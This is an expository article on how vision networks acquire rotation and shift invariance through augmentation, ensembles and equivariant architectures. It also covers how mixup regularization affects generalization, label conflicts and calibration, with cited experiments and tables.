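Gaussian noise moves an example a short distance in every direction. A rotation can move it much further, along a single path where the engineer expects the label to stay the same. An upright 3 shares few dark pixels with an upside-down copy of itself, and may be closer in pixel values to an upright 8. Training on rotated copies teaches a network to give the same answer for a digit and its rotations. For kinds of input the network never saw in training, such as letters or shoes, this symmetry holds only partly in a single network but can hold exactly in the average of many networks.

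### Groups, orbits and two kinds of invariance

A set of transformations is a group if applying any two in a row always gives a member of the set, and every member can be undone by a member of the set. Rotations of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group called *C*₄. Rotations of up to 15 degrees do not form a group, because two 15-degree rotations make a 30-degree one. Leaving an image unchanged and flipping it left to right also form a group, since a second flip undoes the first.

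An input's orbit is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. Under *C*₄, the orbit of a handwritten 3 has four images, while that of a perfectly round 0 has one. Full augmentation trains on the whole orbit of every example, which makes each example's vicinity as large as the group allows.

A function *f* is invariant if *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) for every transformation *g* in the group and every input *x*, and equivariant if *f*(*gx*) = *g f*(*x*). A digit classifier should be invariant to rotation, while a program that marks which pixels belong to the digit should be equivariant, because the marked region should turn with the digit. Either property can be wrong for a task. A flip, for example, turns a *b* into a *d*. Perin and Deny (2024) write in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* that children learning to read have to unlearn mirror symmetry for this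 reason.

For the digit program, "every input" in these definitions means every possible grid of 256 numbers, including letters, shoes and random speckle, but training covers only the orbits of the digits in the training set. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) calls a system fully invariant to shifts if it gives the same answer to any pattern and its shifted version, and partially invariant if it does so only for patterns like those in its training set. The training loss does not favour full invariance over partial invariance.

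The gap appears even in one dimension. Suppose a ReLU network is trained to predict *x*² from points between −2 and 2, together with their mirror images under the reflection that swaps *x* and −*x*. The network can fit all of these points closely and still continue outside that range along two straight lines of slightly different steepness, returning, for example, 17 at *x* = 5 and 15 at *x* = −5. It would then be almost perfectly invariant to the reflection within the training range but not outside it.

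### Single networks on unfamiliar images

Azulay and Weiss tested six convolutional networks in common use at the time on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, shifting or resizing each by a single pixel, a change people can't see. The networks had trained on randomly placed crops, so any crop was as likely to appear in training as the same crop moved over by one pixel. Even so, one version of the network ResNet50 changed its top answer for 14% of test images cropped as in training, and for 29% of those shrunk and placed on a black background. For another version, the figures were 6% and 20%.

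The black background alone might have caused the trouble, so Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the photograph on it. A one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time when the photograph was close to the networks' intended input size, and about 30% of the time for the newer networks when it was less than half that size. They then returned to ordinary crops and scored each image by how closely its ResNet50 features matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. The answer almost never changed for the most typical images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. Photographers tend to centre a dog's face and fill the frame with it, so a network can fit the training set by becoming invariant to shifts of large, centred dogs.

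Most convolutional networks lose exact shift invariance because they discard positions between layers to save computation. Without this step, shifting the image should shift the filter responses and leave their total unchanged. But if a layer keeps only even-numbered positions, a sharp response at an odd one disappears. One of the tested networks kept one position in 60 along each axis, which guarantees exact invariance for only one shift in 3,600. Blurring the responses before discarding positions helped only partly, because later layers can reintroduce fine detail. Networks that did this still changed their answer for about 15% of the shrunken photographs.

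More augmentation didn't produce full invariance either. Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10 with added copies of the images, either shrunk and shifted on a black background or enlarged and cropped. Each kind of copy helped mainly at the sizes it covered. A network that discarded no positions was perfectly invariant to shifts, even at image sizes it wasn't trained on, and was about as accurate as a comparable network that did.

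Checking whether a one-pixel shift changes the top answer is a strict test, because a tiny change in the output is enough when two classes are nearly tied. Azulay and Weiss also measured changes in the predicted probability and found the same dependence on typicality. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, used a graded measure. They rotated each image by every multiple of 45 degrees and calculated how far, on average, the network's outputs for the eight versions were from their mean. They applied this measure to the features just before the final classifier and to the final class probabilities.

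Kvinge and colleagues compared three kinds of network: ordinary convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated digits, networks with rotation equivariance built in, and ordinary networks with random, untrained weights. On unfamiliar images, the features of the augmented networks were much more invariant to rotation than those of the untrained networks, and only a little less invariant than those of the equivariant ones. By this measure, some of the learned symmetry carried over, though they describe the transfer as mild.

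The ranking was different for the class probabilities, where the untrained networks were by far the most invariant and the augmented ones the least. Kvinge and colleagues suspect this is because untrained networks are insensitive to their input. A network that gives every digit a probability of 10% for every image is perfectly invariant to rotation, and also to replacing the image with another one. A high invariance score far from the training data may therefore mean only that the network has stopped responding to its input. Ruling this out requires also checking that its outputs differ between objects.

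Kvinge and colleagues also found that the augmented networks' invariance seemed to arise in the last few layers. In the equivariant networks, the early layers' responses turned with the image, as designed, but the augmented networks did not develop this property at any depth. This fits with the limited transfer of invariance to new kinds of input, since late layers combine features tuned to the training images, although the experiment didn't test that link.

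*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) reports a more optimistic result: in most cases, networks transferred a high degree of learned invariance to out-of-distribution tasks. The researchers made synthetic images by transforming 61 cut-out objects and pasting them onto photographs of nature. They used 18 types of transformation, such as rotation, flipping, blur and changes of hue. To measure invariance, they took two images that differed only in the transformation and divided the distance between their features by the average distance for any two images. A network therefore could not appear invariant just by ignoring its input. Similar trends held on real datasets.

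The groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Features can stay close together on average while the top prediction still changes for images near a decision boundary. The groups also used different data. In the synthetic images, each class is a single object, so all the variation within a class comes from the transformations and backgrounds, and training strongly favors learning them well. ImageNet classes vary in many other ways, and a network trained on them can reach a low loss with an invariance that works only for typical photographs.

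### The average of many networks

A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that this average can be equivariant at every input, however unlike the training data, even though its members are not. They assumed infinitely wide networks, an average over all possible starting weights, training with squared error, a finite symmetry group, and a training set that contains every transformed copy of each example.

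The proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, Θ(*x*, *x*′), which measures how much a small training step on the input *x*′ moves the output at *x*. In an infinitely wide network, this kernel stays fixed throughout training. The average output after time *t* then has an exact formula:

$$\bar f_t(x) = \Theta(x, X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\eta\,\Theta(X,X)\,t}\right)Y$$

Here *X* is the set of training inputs, *Y* is their targets and η is the learning rate. The prediction at *x* is a weighted sum of the kernel values between *x* and the training inputs. The proof for an ordinary fully connected network and an invariant label has three steps.

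1. Turning both inputs leaves the kernel unchanged, so Θ(*gx*, *gx*′) = Θ(*x*, *x*′). A quarter-turn only rearranges the pixels, and the random starting weights follow the same distribution for every pixel.
2. Turning the whole training set only reorders it, because it contains every orbit in full. By step 1, this reordering can move from one side of the matrix Θ(*X*, *X*) to the other without changing the result, and the same is true of the inverse and the exponential in the formula.
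3. Turning the test input *x* therefore has the same effect as reordering the targets *Y*. All the images in an orbit have the same target, so the reordering changes nothing, and the prediction for *gx* equals the prediction for *x*.

If the training set is the orbit of a single image, with members *x*₁ to *x*₄ and the same target for each, the formula reduces to a constant times Θ(*x*, *x*₁) + Θ(*x*, *x*₂) + Θ(*x*, *x*₃) + Θ(*x*, *x*₄). A quarter-turn of *x* reorders the four terms without changing their sum, whether *x* is a digit, a shoe or speckle.

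The theorem guarantees that predictions are consistent, but not that they are accurate. In the example with *x*², networks that continue in straight lines from the edge of the training range might average 16 at both 5 and −5, which is symmetric, but the true value is 25. The guarantee is even weaker early in training, because at *t* = 0 the formula gives zero for every input and is invariant only because it is constant.

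Gerken and Kessel tested the theorem on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. Each site on a 5 by 5 lattice has a spin of +1 or −1, and the energy depends on how many neighbouring spins agree, so a quarter-turn of the lattice doesn't change it. They trained ensembles of 100 to 10,000 networks to predict the energy, using all four rotations of each lattice. For the out-of-distribution test, they replaced the spins with Gaussian random numbers of typical size 20. A single network's predictions varied by 82% of a typical true energy across the rotations of one lattice. For large ensembles of wide networks, the variation was about 0.8%.

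That ratio is about what we would expect if the networks' deviations from the symmetry were independent with a mean of zero, since averaging 10,000 such deviations shrinks them by a factor of √10,000, or 100. The individual networks therefore deviated widely from the symmetry, but without a shared bias that would have remained after averaging.

In practice an ensemble has far fewer members. Gerken and Kessel derived a bound on how many it needs. If the members' outputs have a variance of 1, about 485 members are enough to come within 0.1 of the ideal average with 95% probability, and halving the permitted error quadruples that number. A rougher average is enough for some purposes. Gerken and Kessel trained convolutional networks on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, with complete orbits under 4, 8 or 16 equally spaced rotations. They then showed the networks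 handwritten digits and counted how many images in each orbit, including the unrotated digit, got the same answer as the unrotated digit. The ensembles had 100 members, and all the methods used roughly the same number of parameters.

| Method | 4 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, single network | 3.41 | 6.73 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation, ensemble | 3.85 | 7.72 | 15.24 |
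| Equivariant network | 4.00 | 7.71 | 15.08 |
| Network that first turns each input to a standard angle | 4.00 | 7.45 | 12.41 |

With four rotations, the single augmented networks gave a matching answer for about 80% of the turned digits, and the ensembles for about 95%. The equivariant networks are exact for quarter-turns but not for smaller turns, which require the software to interpolate between pixels. The ensembles did just as well on those smaller turns. All the answers are names of clothes, so none of them is correct, and a network that gave every digit the same label would get a perfect score. Gerken and Kessel guarded against this in a separate experiment on microscope images of bowel tissue by constructing unfamiliar inputs on which the untrained ensemble gave a balanced range of confident answers. Ensembles of 5 and 20 networks were again more consistent than their members.

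Nordenfors and Flinth (2024), in *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation*, showed that infinite width is unnecessary. They replaced the kernel argument with one about pairs of networks, which is easiest to follow for the one-dimensional reflection. Reversing the sign of every weight that multiplies the input *x* turns a network into its mirror twin, whose output at *x* equals the original's output at −*x*. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian centred on zero, both networks are equally likely. The augmented training set is its own mirror image, so training changes both networks in matching ways and they remain twins. If one returns 17 at 5 and 15 at −5, the other returns 15 at 5 and 17 at −5. The average outputs at 5 and −5 over all such pairs must therefore be equal.

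The general proof covers networks of any width, ordinary stochastic training with a random transformation at each step, and continuous groups such as rotations by any angle. Its two main conditions are that the distribution of starting weights is symmetric under the group and that the architecture can represent the transformed version of every network it can represent. A convolutional network fails the second condition for quarter-turns if its square filters can use one corner but not the other three. The proof also assumes that the network's nonlinear steps preserve the symmetry, that the group is compact (which excludes unlimited shifts), and that the architecture can represent at least one equivariant network.

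Nordenfors and Flinth trained ensembles of 1,000 small networks on digits randomly rotated by quarter-turns, then tested them on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. With symmetric filters, the ensembles gave the same answer for an average of 3.89 of the four rotations of each photograph. With filters that broke the second condition, the average fell to 3.82 if the starting weights were symmetric and 3.66 if they weren't. The theory doesn't explain why the drop was so small, although the filters were only slightly asymmetric.

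These theorems are compatible with the failures that Azulay and Weiss found, because an engineer usually deploys a single network, which need not be symmetric even though the average over networks is. For a small group such as quarter-turns, averaging one network's outputs over all four rotations of an input gives the same guarantee with less compute than an ensemble. The result is exactly invariant to quarter-turns, whatever the network has learned. An ensemble has the advantage that disagreement between its members also gives an estimate of uncertainty.

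### When some poses are missing

The second step of Gerken and Kessel's proof fails if even one image is missing from one orbit, because rotating the images in the training set then no longer gives the same set. Perin and Deny studied this case. They turned each handwritten digit to eight equally spaced angles and trained networks on all eight for nine of the ten classes. For the remaining class, say the 5s, they left out the upright pose. A network that had learned from the other classes that rotation doesn't change a digit's class should recognise an upright 5.

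The networks mostly did not extend the symmetry to the incomplete class. Perin and Deny tested a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with each digit in turn as the incomplete class. All three were accurate on new images in the poses they had seen and considerably worse on the missing pose. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy improved only when the orbits included more angles, and it rose gradually, with no sudden jump to suggest that the networks had learned the general rule.

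To explain this, Perin and Deny worked out the error for a simple case with the kernel of an infinitely wide network. There are two classes with targets 1 and −1, and each class is the orbit of one image. The images alternate between the classes around a ring, and one of them is missing from training. The error at the missing image is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1} \rangle}$$

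The λ values are the eigenvalues of the matrix of kernel similarities. Each corresponds to a wave around the ring and measures how readily the network learns that wave. The fastest wave, with eigenvalue λ<sub>*N*</sub>, switches sign from each image to the next, as the targets do. The angle brackets mean the average over all waves.

Suppose each class has two images, and each image has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.2 with the other image of its class and 0.5 with each image of the other class. The eigenvalues are then 2.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The network predicts −1.5 for an image whose target is 1, an error of about 2.5, because the image's two nearest neighbours on the ring belong to the wrong class. If the similarity between classes falls to 0.1, the prediction rises to 0.05, barely on the correct side of zero. If the similarity within each class then rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the prediction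 reaches 0.54.

These two changes correspond to Perin and Deny's two conditions for success: the classes must be well separated, and each orbit must be dense, with neighbouring poses close together. The kernel determines closeness in both cases. The network recognises the missing pose if that pose resembles the neighbouring poses of the same digit more than it resembles other digits. At 45-degree intervals it often doesn't, while at smaller intervals it usually does. The calculation doesn't take a rule from the other classes' complete orbits and apply it to this digit.

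If the architecture in this example has the symmetry built in, the two images of a class have a similarity of 1, two of the eigenvalues become zero and the error vanishes. Perin and Deny confirmed this for shifted digits, using a convolutional network that averages its responses over all positions. The same network had low but nonzero errors on rotated digits, because averaging over positions doesn't make it invariant to rotation.

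Applying the formula to real digits required several approximations, since real orbits don't alternate neatly around a ring. Even so, it roughly reproduced how the accuracy of an ordinary trained network rose with the number of angles. The formula includes no mechanism for learning a symmetry, so the match suggests that the trained network had none either. Perin and Deny leave open whether networks could do better in other conditions. They tested only digits, and the kernel of the infinitely wide networks they analysed never changes during training, whereas some finite networks adapt their features substantially. They mention 2025 work by Jacot and colleagues in which such feature-learning networks learned symmetries, though of a different kind from image rotations.

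Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, found a similar problem in datasets with a few large classes and many small ones. Networks were less invariant on the small classes, even to transformations that affect every class alike. A network sees many variations of the same kind of object in a large class, but little of what it learns from them helps with a class that has only a handful of examples. Augmentation can fill this gap if the engineer knows the transformation, because software can generate all the transformed versions of an example as easily for a rare class as for a common one. However, the engineer has to apply it to every class, not just those that already have varied examples.

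### Building the symmetry in

An equivariant architecture restricts the functions a network can represent. For example, a network can apply each filter at all eight multiples of 45 degrees and then pool the results. Apart from interpolation errors, this makes the network invariant to those rotations for every input, even before training. Kvinge and colleagues therefore suggest that such architectures may be the safer choice when invariance is critical and unfamiliar data are likely.

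A network can also be designed to represent the transformation separately, without building the symmetry into every layer. In *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*, Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) used a network that represents an image's angle and content separately, then rebuilds the image from the two. After training on the digits 0 to 4, it could tell whether two images of the digits 5 to 9 were rotations of the same picture. It also did well when they trained it on digits and tested it on clothing, or the reverse. A similar network without the separate angle did worse on the unseen digits.

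Building in a symmetry requires layers designed for each group, which most standard architectures lack. A strict symmetry can also remove useful information. Azulay and Weiss warn that full invariance may reduce accuracy on datasets such as ImageNet, where an object's position and size are partly predictable. Augmentation is more flexible, because an engineer can rotate copies by up to 15 degrees without committing to a whole group. Both approaches reduce the number of examples needed, since each example stands for its whole orbit.

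Brehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested whether the choice between equivariance and augmentation still matters with large amounts of data and computing power. They trained transformers to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects. The equivariant version learned more from a given number of examples, but the ordinary one caught up when it trained for long enough on augmented data. At every compute budget they tried, however, the equivariant version did better. Augmentation could therefore make up for missing examples, but the network still had to use computation to learn the symmetry. Vadgama and colleagues (2025) compared the approaches on a range of datasets and also found that equivariant models did better when their symmetry matched the geometry of the task.

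Some prominent systems nevertheless rely on augmentation. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 program for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, generates the positions of atoms with a diffusion model that has no built-in rotational symmetry. Instead, its developers randomly rotated and shifted the molecules during training. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had the symmetry built into the part that produced the structure. AlphaFold 3 shows that augmentation can be good enough for a demanding scientific task, but comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation, because much else changed between them.

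Both methods, in their simple forms, fail to cover many everyday symmetries. When a chair turns in three dimensions, it reveals surfaces that the original photograph didn't show, so rearranging the photograph's pixels can't produce the new image. An engineer can't generate the orbit from one photograph or easily design layers that respect the symmetry. A network has to learn such changes from whatever poses its training data contain, which is close to the situation in Perin and Deny's experiment. They cite a 2025 study by Ollikka and colleagues in which people recognised objects in unusual poses better than state-of-the-art vision networks and most models that combine vision with language.

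## Mixup: assuming that labels change linearly between examples

Rotating or flipping an image only makes sense if the engineer knows that the label will stay correct. For many kinds of data, such as a table of blood measurements, no comparable transformation is obvious. Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2017, avoids this problem by combining training examples. It takes a weighted average of two inputs and uses the same weights to average their labels. The method assumes that the correct label changes linearly along the straight line between any two examples.

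To make a new example, the software picks two training examples at random, draws a weight λ between 0 and 1 from the distribution Beta(α, α), and computes

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each label is a list of numbers, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose λ is 0.7, the first image shows a 3 and the second shows an 8. A pixel with a darkness of 0.9 in the first image and 0.2 in the second becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The new label is 0.7 for "3" and 0.3 for "8". Cross-entropy is lowest when the network returns these two probabilities, and even then it is 0.61, not zero. *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calculates that the average loss can't fall below 0.45 for ten equally common classes when every λ is equally likely.

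Under mixup, the vicinity of an example is the set of line segments joining it to all the other examples, and the setting α controls how far the blends tend to lie from the original examples. When α is 1, every λ is equally likely. Smaller values push λ towards 0 or 1, so that one example dominates, and larger values concentrate it around one half. The smaller of the two weights averages 0.10 for α = 0.2, 0.25 for α = 1 and 0.45 for α = 32. As α approaches zero, the vicinal risk becomes the empirical risk again.

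With the training pairs (−1, −1) and (1, 1), every mixup blend has a target equal to its input, so the best line has a slope of 1, as it does without augmentation. Gaussian noise lowered the slope to 0.8. To fit the blends, an unrestricted model must return *x* for every *x* between −1 and 1. There are no blends outside that interval, so its prediction at *x* = 3 could be anything.

### Why unrealistic blends can help

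An equal blend of a dog photo and a truck photo looks like a double exposure, unlike most photographs. In *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018) explain why training on such blends can still be useful. The classification task doesn't specify a label for a blended image, so training a network to give a particular one need not make it wrong about real images. This training does rule out many functions that fit the training examples but behave erratically between them. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced mixup, also argue that a linear change is one of the simplest ways to get from one label to another.

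The mixup paper tested this on CIFAR-10 by comparing networks trained with and without mixup at points between random pairs of training images. The network trained without mixup more often predicted a class that neither image belonged to, and its loss changed more sharply with small changes to the input.

Blending also makes it harder for a network to memorise labels, because the network rarely receives exactly the same input twice. Zhang and colleagues replaced 80% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. A network trained without mixup learned over 99% of the random labels and misclassified 73.9% of the correctly labelled test images. A network trained with mixup at α = 32 predicted a different label for 85% of the randomly labelled training images and misclassified 30.9% of the test images.

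The results with correct labels were more modest. The table gives test errors, or validation errors for ImageNet, from the original experiments.

| Data and network | Without mixup | With mixup |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 90 passes through the data | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 200 passes | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
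| Spoken commands, VGG-11 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Spoken commands, LeNet | 10.3% | 11.3% |

Mixup helped more in the longer ImageNet run, and it hurt LeNet, the smaller of the two speech networks. This fits Chapelle and colleagues' account of the function class, because a model with limited capacity has less need for further restriction. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that several later studies confirmed mixup's advantages.

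Zhang and colleagues also tested variants of mixup to see which of its components mattered. They trained the CIFAR-10 network on each variant with two strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The table shows the lower of the two errors.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 test error |
|---|---|
| No mixing | 5.18% |
| Mixup: inputs and labels, random pairs | 4.24% |
| Inputs and labels, with one of the 200 nearest neighbours | 4.98% |
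| Inputs only, keeping the label of the closer original | 5.17% |
| Inputs only, random pairs from the same class | 5.23% |
| Label smoothing, unchanged inputs | 5.02% |
| Gaussian noise of width 0.05, unchanged labels | 5.04% |

Most of the gain required mixing the labels as well as the inputs, and mixing examples from different classes. Blending images within a class, which leaves no doubt about the label, didn't help at all. These figures come from one network on one dataset, so the small differences among the weaker methods mean little.

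### Shrinking towards the mean

Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, rewrote the mixup loss as an ordinary loss on altered examples with added noise. In any blend, call the example with the larger weight the original and the other one its partner. The larger weight θ lies between one half and 1 and has some mean θ̄. The partner is a random example, so on average it contributes the mean input x̄ and the mean label ȳ. The average blend made from original *i* is therefore

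$$\tilde x_i = \bar x + \bar\theta\,(x_i - \bar x), \qquad \tilde y_i = \bar y + \bar\theta\,(y_i - \bar y)$$

Individual blends differ from this average by δ in the input and ε in the label, both with mean zero. The rewriting is exact for any model and any loss.

For α = 1, θ̄ is 0.75, so every image moves a quarter of the way towards the average image. With ten equally common classes, the target for the correct class falls from 1 to 0.775, and each of the others rises from 0 to 0.025. On its own, this change to the labels is label smoothing. But in mixup, the scatter in the label is correlated with the scatter in the input, because the same weight and partner determine both.

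The effect of the correlation is easiest to see with one input, one output and squared error. Let *v* be the variance of δ and *c* its covariance with ε. Expanding the loss to second order, as Bishop did for noise, gives

$$E\left[(f(\tilde x+\delta)-\tilde y-\varepsilon)^2\right] \approx (f(\tilde x)-\tilde y)^2 + v\left(f'(\tilde x)-\frac{c}{v}\right)^2 + v\,(f(\tilde x)-\tilde y)\,f''(\tilde x) + \text{constant}$$

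Gaussian noise leaves the labels unchanged, so *c* is zero and the second term favours a flat function. Mixup instead favours a slope of *c*/*v*, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the shrunken examples, with extra weight on the example in question. In the two-point case this slope is 1. The third term concerns curvature and is the same as for noise.

A linear model's predictions already change linearly between examples, so mixup has nothing to correct. Carratino and colleagues proved that mixup leaves the result of linear least-squares regression unchanged. Chidambaram and colleagues found that mixup and ordinary training almost always produce the same boundary for linear classifiers on random Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples. Mixup can make a visible difference when the model is nonlinear. On two interlocking half-moons of points, a two-layer network trained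 without mixup separated the classes almost entirely by their horizontal position, while the networks trained with mixup learned a curved boundary.

With cross-entropy, the penalty on the slope weakens as a predicted probability approaches 0 or 1. The shrunken labels keep predictions away from those extremes, so the penalty remains active even for easy examples. Carratino and colleagues suggest that this interaction may explain why mixing only the inputs works poorly.

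The expansion, unlike the shrinking, is only approximate. It is accurate for small perturbations, but a mixup blend can lie halfway to another image. Carratino and colleagues tested it by training LeNet on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss, and the training and test curves resembled those of real mixup. They had to drop the curvature term because it made training unstable, so the test supports the slope penalty as a description of mixup in a small network. It doesn't show how accurate the approximation is in larger ones.

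### When a blend contradicts an example

Suppose a training set has three points on a line, with 0 and 2 in class 1 and the middle point, 1, in class 2. Any blend of 0 and 2 gets the label "class 1", including the half-and-half blend, which lands exactly on 1. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on blends of these points. At the middle point, the network gave the wrong class a probability of 0.156 for α = 1, 0.603 for α = 32 and 0.650 for α = 128, so it misclassified one of its three training examples at the two larger settings.

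Counting pairs explains these numbers. The software picks two points independently, so there are nine equally likely ordered pairs. When α is large, almost all blends lie near the midpoint of their pair. The blends close to 1 then come from (0, 2) and (2, 0), labeled "class 1", and from (1, 1), labeled "class 2". The best smooth prediction there gives class 1 a probability of two thirds, and the trained network came close to that at α = 128. When α is 1, the blends of 0 and 2 are spread over the whole interval, so few land near the middle. Averaging the labels of all blends within 0.1 of the middle point gives class 1 a probability of about 14%.

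A function that could change its answer at a single point would still classify all three examples correctly, because the pair (1, 1) puts a ninth of the blends exactly on 1, while the other pairs spread theirs over a continuous range. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that, if such jumps are allowed, the minimiser of the mixup loss correctly classifies every example in any finite dataset. Neural networks are continuous, so for them the result also requires that no training example lies strictly between another example and an example of a different class. When this condition holds, the minimiser classifies all the training examples correctly and is continuous at each of them.

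Real image datasets seem to come close to meeting the condition. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with α as high as 1,024, where nearly every blend is a midpoint. After 50 passes, its accuracy on the original training images was within one percentage point of ordinary training, even though it saw almost no unblended images, since the software pairs an image with itself only once per pass on average. They also proved that the midpoints of six or more randomly drawn points almost always determine the points themselves, but the proof doesn't explain how a network recovers the original points.

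They also measured how close the blends came to images of other classes, using a fifth of each dataset. None came close enough to cause a conflict, given how steeply a deep network's output can change. The check left out images from the two classes in the blend, although a blend that matches one of those would also have the wrong label.

Guo and colleagues had been more pessimistic. They use the term "manifold intrusion" for cases where a blend coincides with a realistic input that has a different label. The manifold is the set of all valid inputs. In their examples, blends of handwritten digits look like an 8, including one that is half a 1 and half a 5. Mixup labels that blend as half of each, and a network can't match both this label and the label of a real 8. They found that mixup with its default α increased the error on four of eight datasets: from 0.52% to 0.57% on MNIST, from 7.68%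 to 7.88% on a fifth of CIFAR-10, from 28.47% to 29.39% on a fifth of CIFAR-100, and from 53.00% to 54.89% on small crops of ImageNet photographs.

Guo and colleagues attribute these losses to intrusion, but the evidence is mostly indirect. A blend that looks like an 8 to a person can still be far from any real 8 in pixel values, because its strokes are only half as dark wherever just one of the two digits has ink. Chidambaram and colleagues say their results challenge the view that label conflicts explain poor performance at high α. The two groups disagree partly because Chidambaram and colleagues looked for blends that collide with existing images, whereas Guo and colleagues also count collisions with valid images that nobody has collected.

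Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, uses a second network to choose the range of λ for each pair. A discriminator trained to distinguish blends from real images guides the choice, and the method favours blends that are easy to recognise as blends. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 3.52%, compared with 4.24% for standard mixup, and it beat both standard mixup and no mixup on all eight datasets. Without the discriminator, its error on CIFAR-100 rose from 20.97% to 24.75%, barely better than with no mixup. For CIFAR-10, the chosen weights were typically between 0.48 and 0.51, so the most useful blends were about as far from both originals as possible. Unrealistic blends may therefore be safer than realistic ones, because they have no true label that the assigned label could contradict.

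### Accuracy that falls with long training

A mixed label can be wrong even if the blend doesn't coincide with any training example. Suppose the true function is *x*² and the examples are at 0 and 2. Mixup gives their midpoint the target 2, but the true value is 1. For this function, the mixed target is too high by λ(1 − λ)*d*², where *d* is the distance between the two inputs. These errors all have the same sign, so they don't cancel out over many blends. Every mixed target would be correct only if the true function were linear.

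Liu and colleagues studied what such errors do in long training runs. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes, with and without mixup and with no other augmentation. With mixup, test accuracy began to fall after about 200 passes, even though the training loss was still decreasing. Test accuracy did not decline this way in ordinary training, though it was lower than with mixup for roughly the first 400 passes. The decline began earlier when they used less data and later when they added random crops and flips. It also occurred on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

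Liu and colleagues' explanation resembles the one Bonnaire and colleagues gave for memorisation in diffusion models. A network first learns the broad pattern, which most of the mixed labels get approximately right, and later fits the errors in those labels. Liu and colleagues derived this for a regression model in which only the last layer is trained. An exact formula gives the model's weights at any point in training. One term, which dominates early, moves the weights towards the solution for the true targets, and the other, which dominates late, moves them towards fitting the errors. The resulting upper limit on the test error falls and then rises as training continues.

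An upper limit with that shape doesn't prove that the error has the same shape, and the model is much simpler than a deep classifier. But a small regression experiment showed the predicted rise, which began earlier when λ was always one half, where the errors in the targets are largest. Stronger evidence is that the decline didn't occur when Liu and colleagues switched from mixup to ordinary training at a suitable point. Switching too early lost some of mixup's benefit, and the harm remained if they switched too late. Chidambaram and colleagues trained for 50 passes, stopping well before the decline began in Liu and colleagues' runs, so the two sets of results are compatible.

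### Confidence on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Mixup trains a network to give intermediate confidence between classes. For an equal blend of a cat image and a dog image, the target is 50% for each class, while a network trained without mixup may switch abruptly from near-certainty in one class to near-certainty in the other. Mixup also lowers confidence on ordinary test images. Carratino and colleagues compared three versions of LeNet on CIFAR-10 and found that the standard version made very confident predictions, label smoothing reduced the confidence, and mixup reduced it further.

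Lower confidence is useful only if it matches accuracy. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 70% of the images it classifies with 70% confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Carratino and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which mixup improved calibration, but they found that it can also make a network underconfident. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had a calibration error of 2.4 percentage points with α = 0.25 and 7.1 points with α = 0.5.

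The network has learned from shrunken inputs and labels, so the software can correct for this by moving each test image towards the mean image in the same way and then stretching the network's outputs back, by about 22% for α = 0.5. The table compares a network with and without this correction. ImageNetV2 contains newer photographs of the same classes, ImageNet-C contains corrupted images, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its makers chose because a classifier got them wrong.

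| Test images | Accuracy, uncorrected | Calibration error, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7% | 7.1 points | 77.8% | 2.8 points |
| ImageNetV2 | 65.8% | 4.2 points | 65.9% | 7.2 points |
| ImageNet-C | 47.6% | 7.9 points | 47.2% | 11.0 points |
| ImageNet-A | 2.3% | 31.6 points | 2.3% | 43.2 points |

The correction raises the network's confidence. This improved calibration on the standard test images, where the network was underconfident, but worsened it on the three less familiar sets. On corrupted CIFAR images, the correction did more harm as the corruption got stronger. The uncorrected network's lower confidence therefore helped on unfamiliar images, partly because accuracy had fallen closer to it. But on ImageNet-A, the uncorrected network was right about 2% of the time and still overconfident by more than 30 points.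 The table doesn't include a network trained without mixup, so it can't show how much of the low confidence came from mixup.

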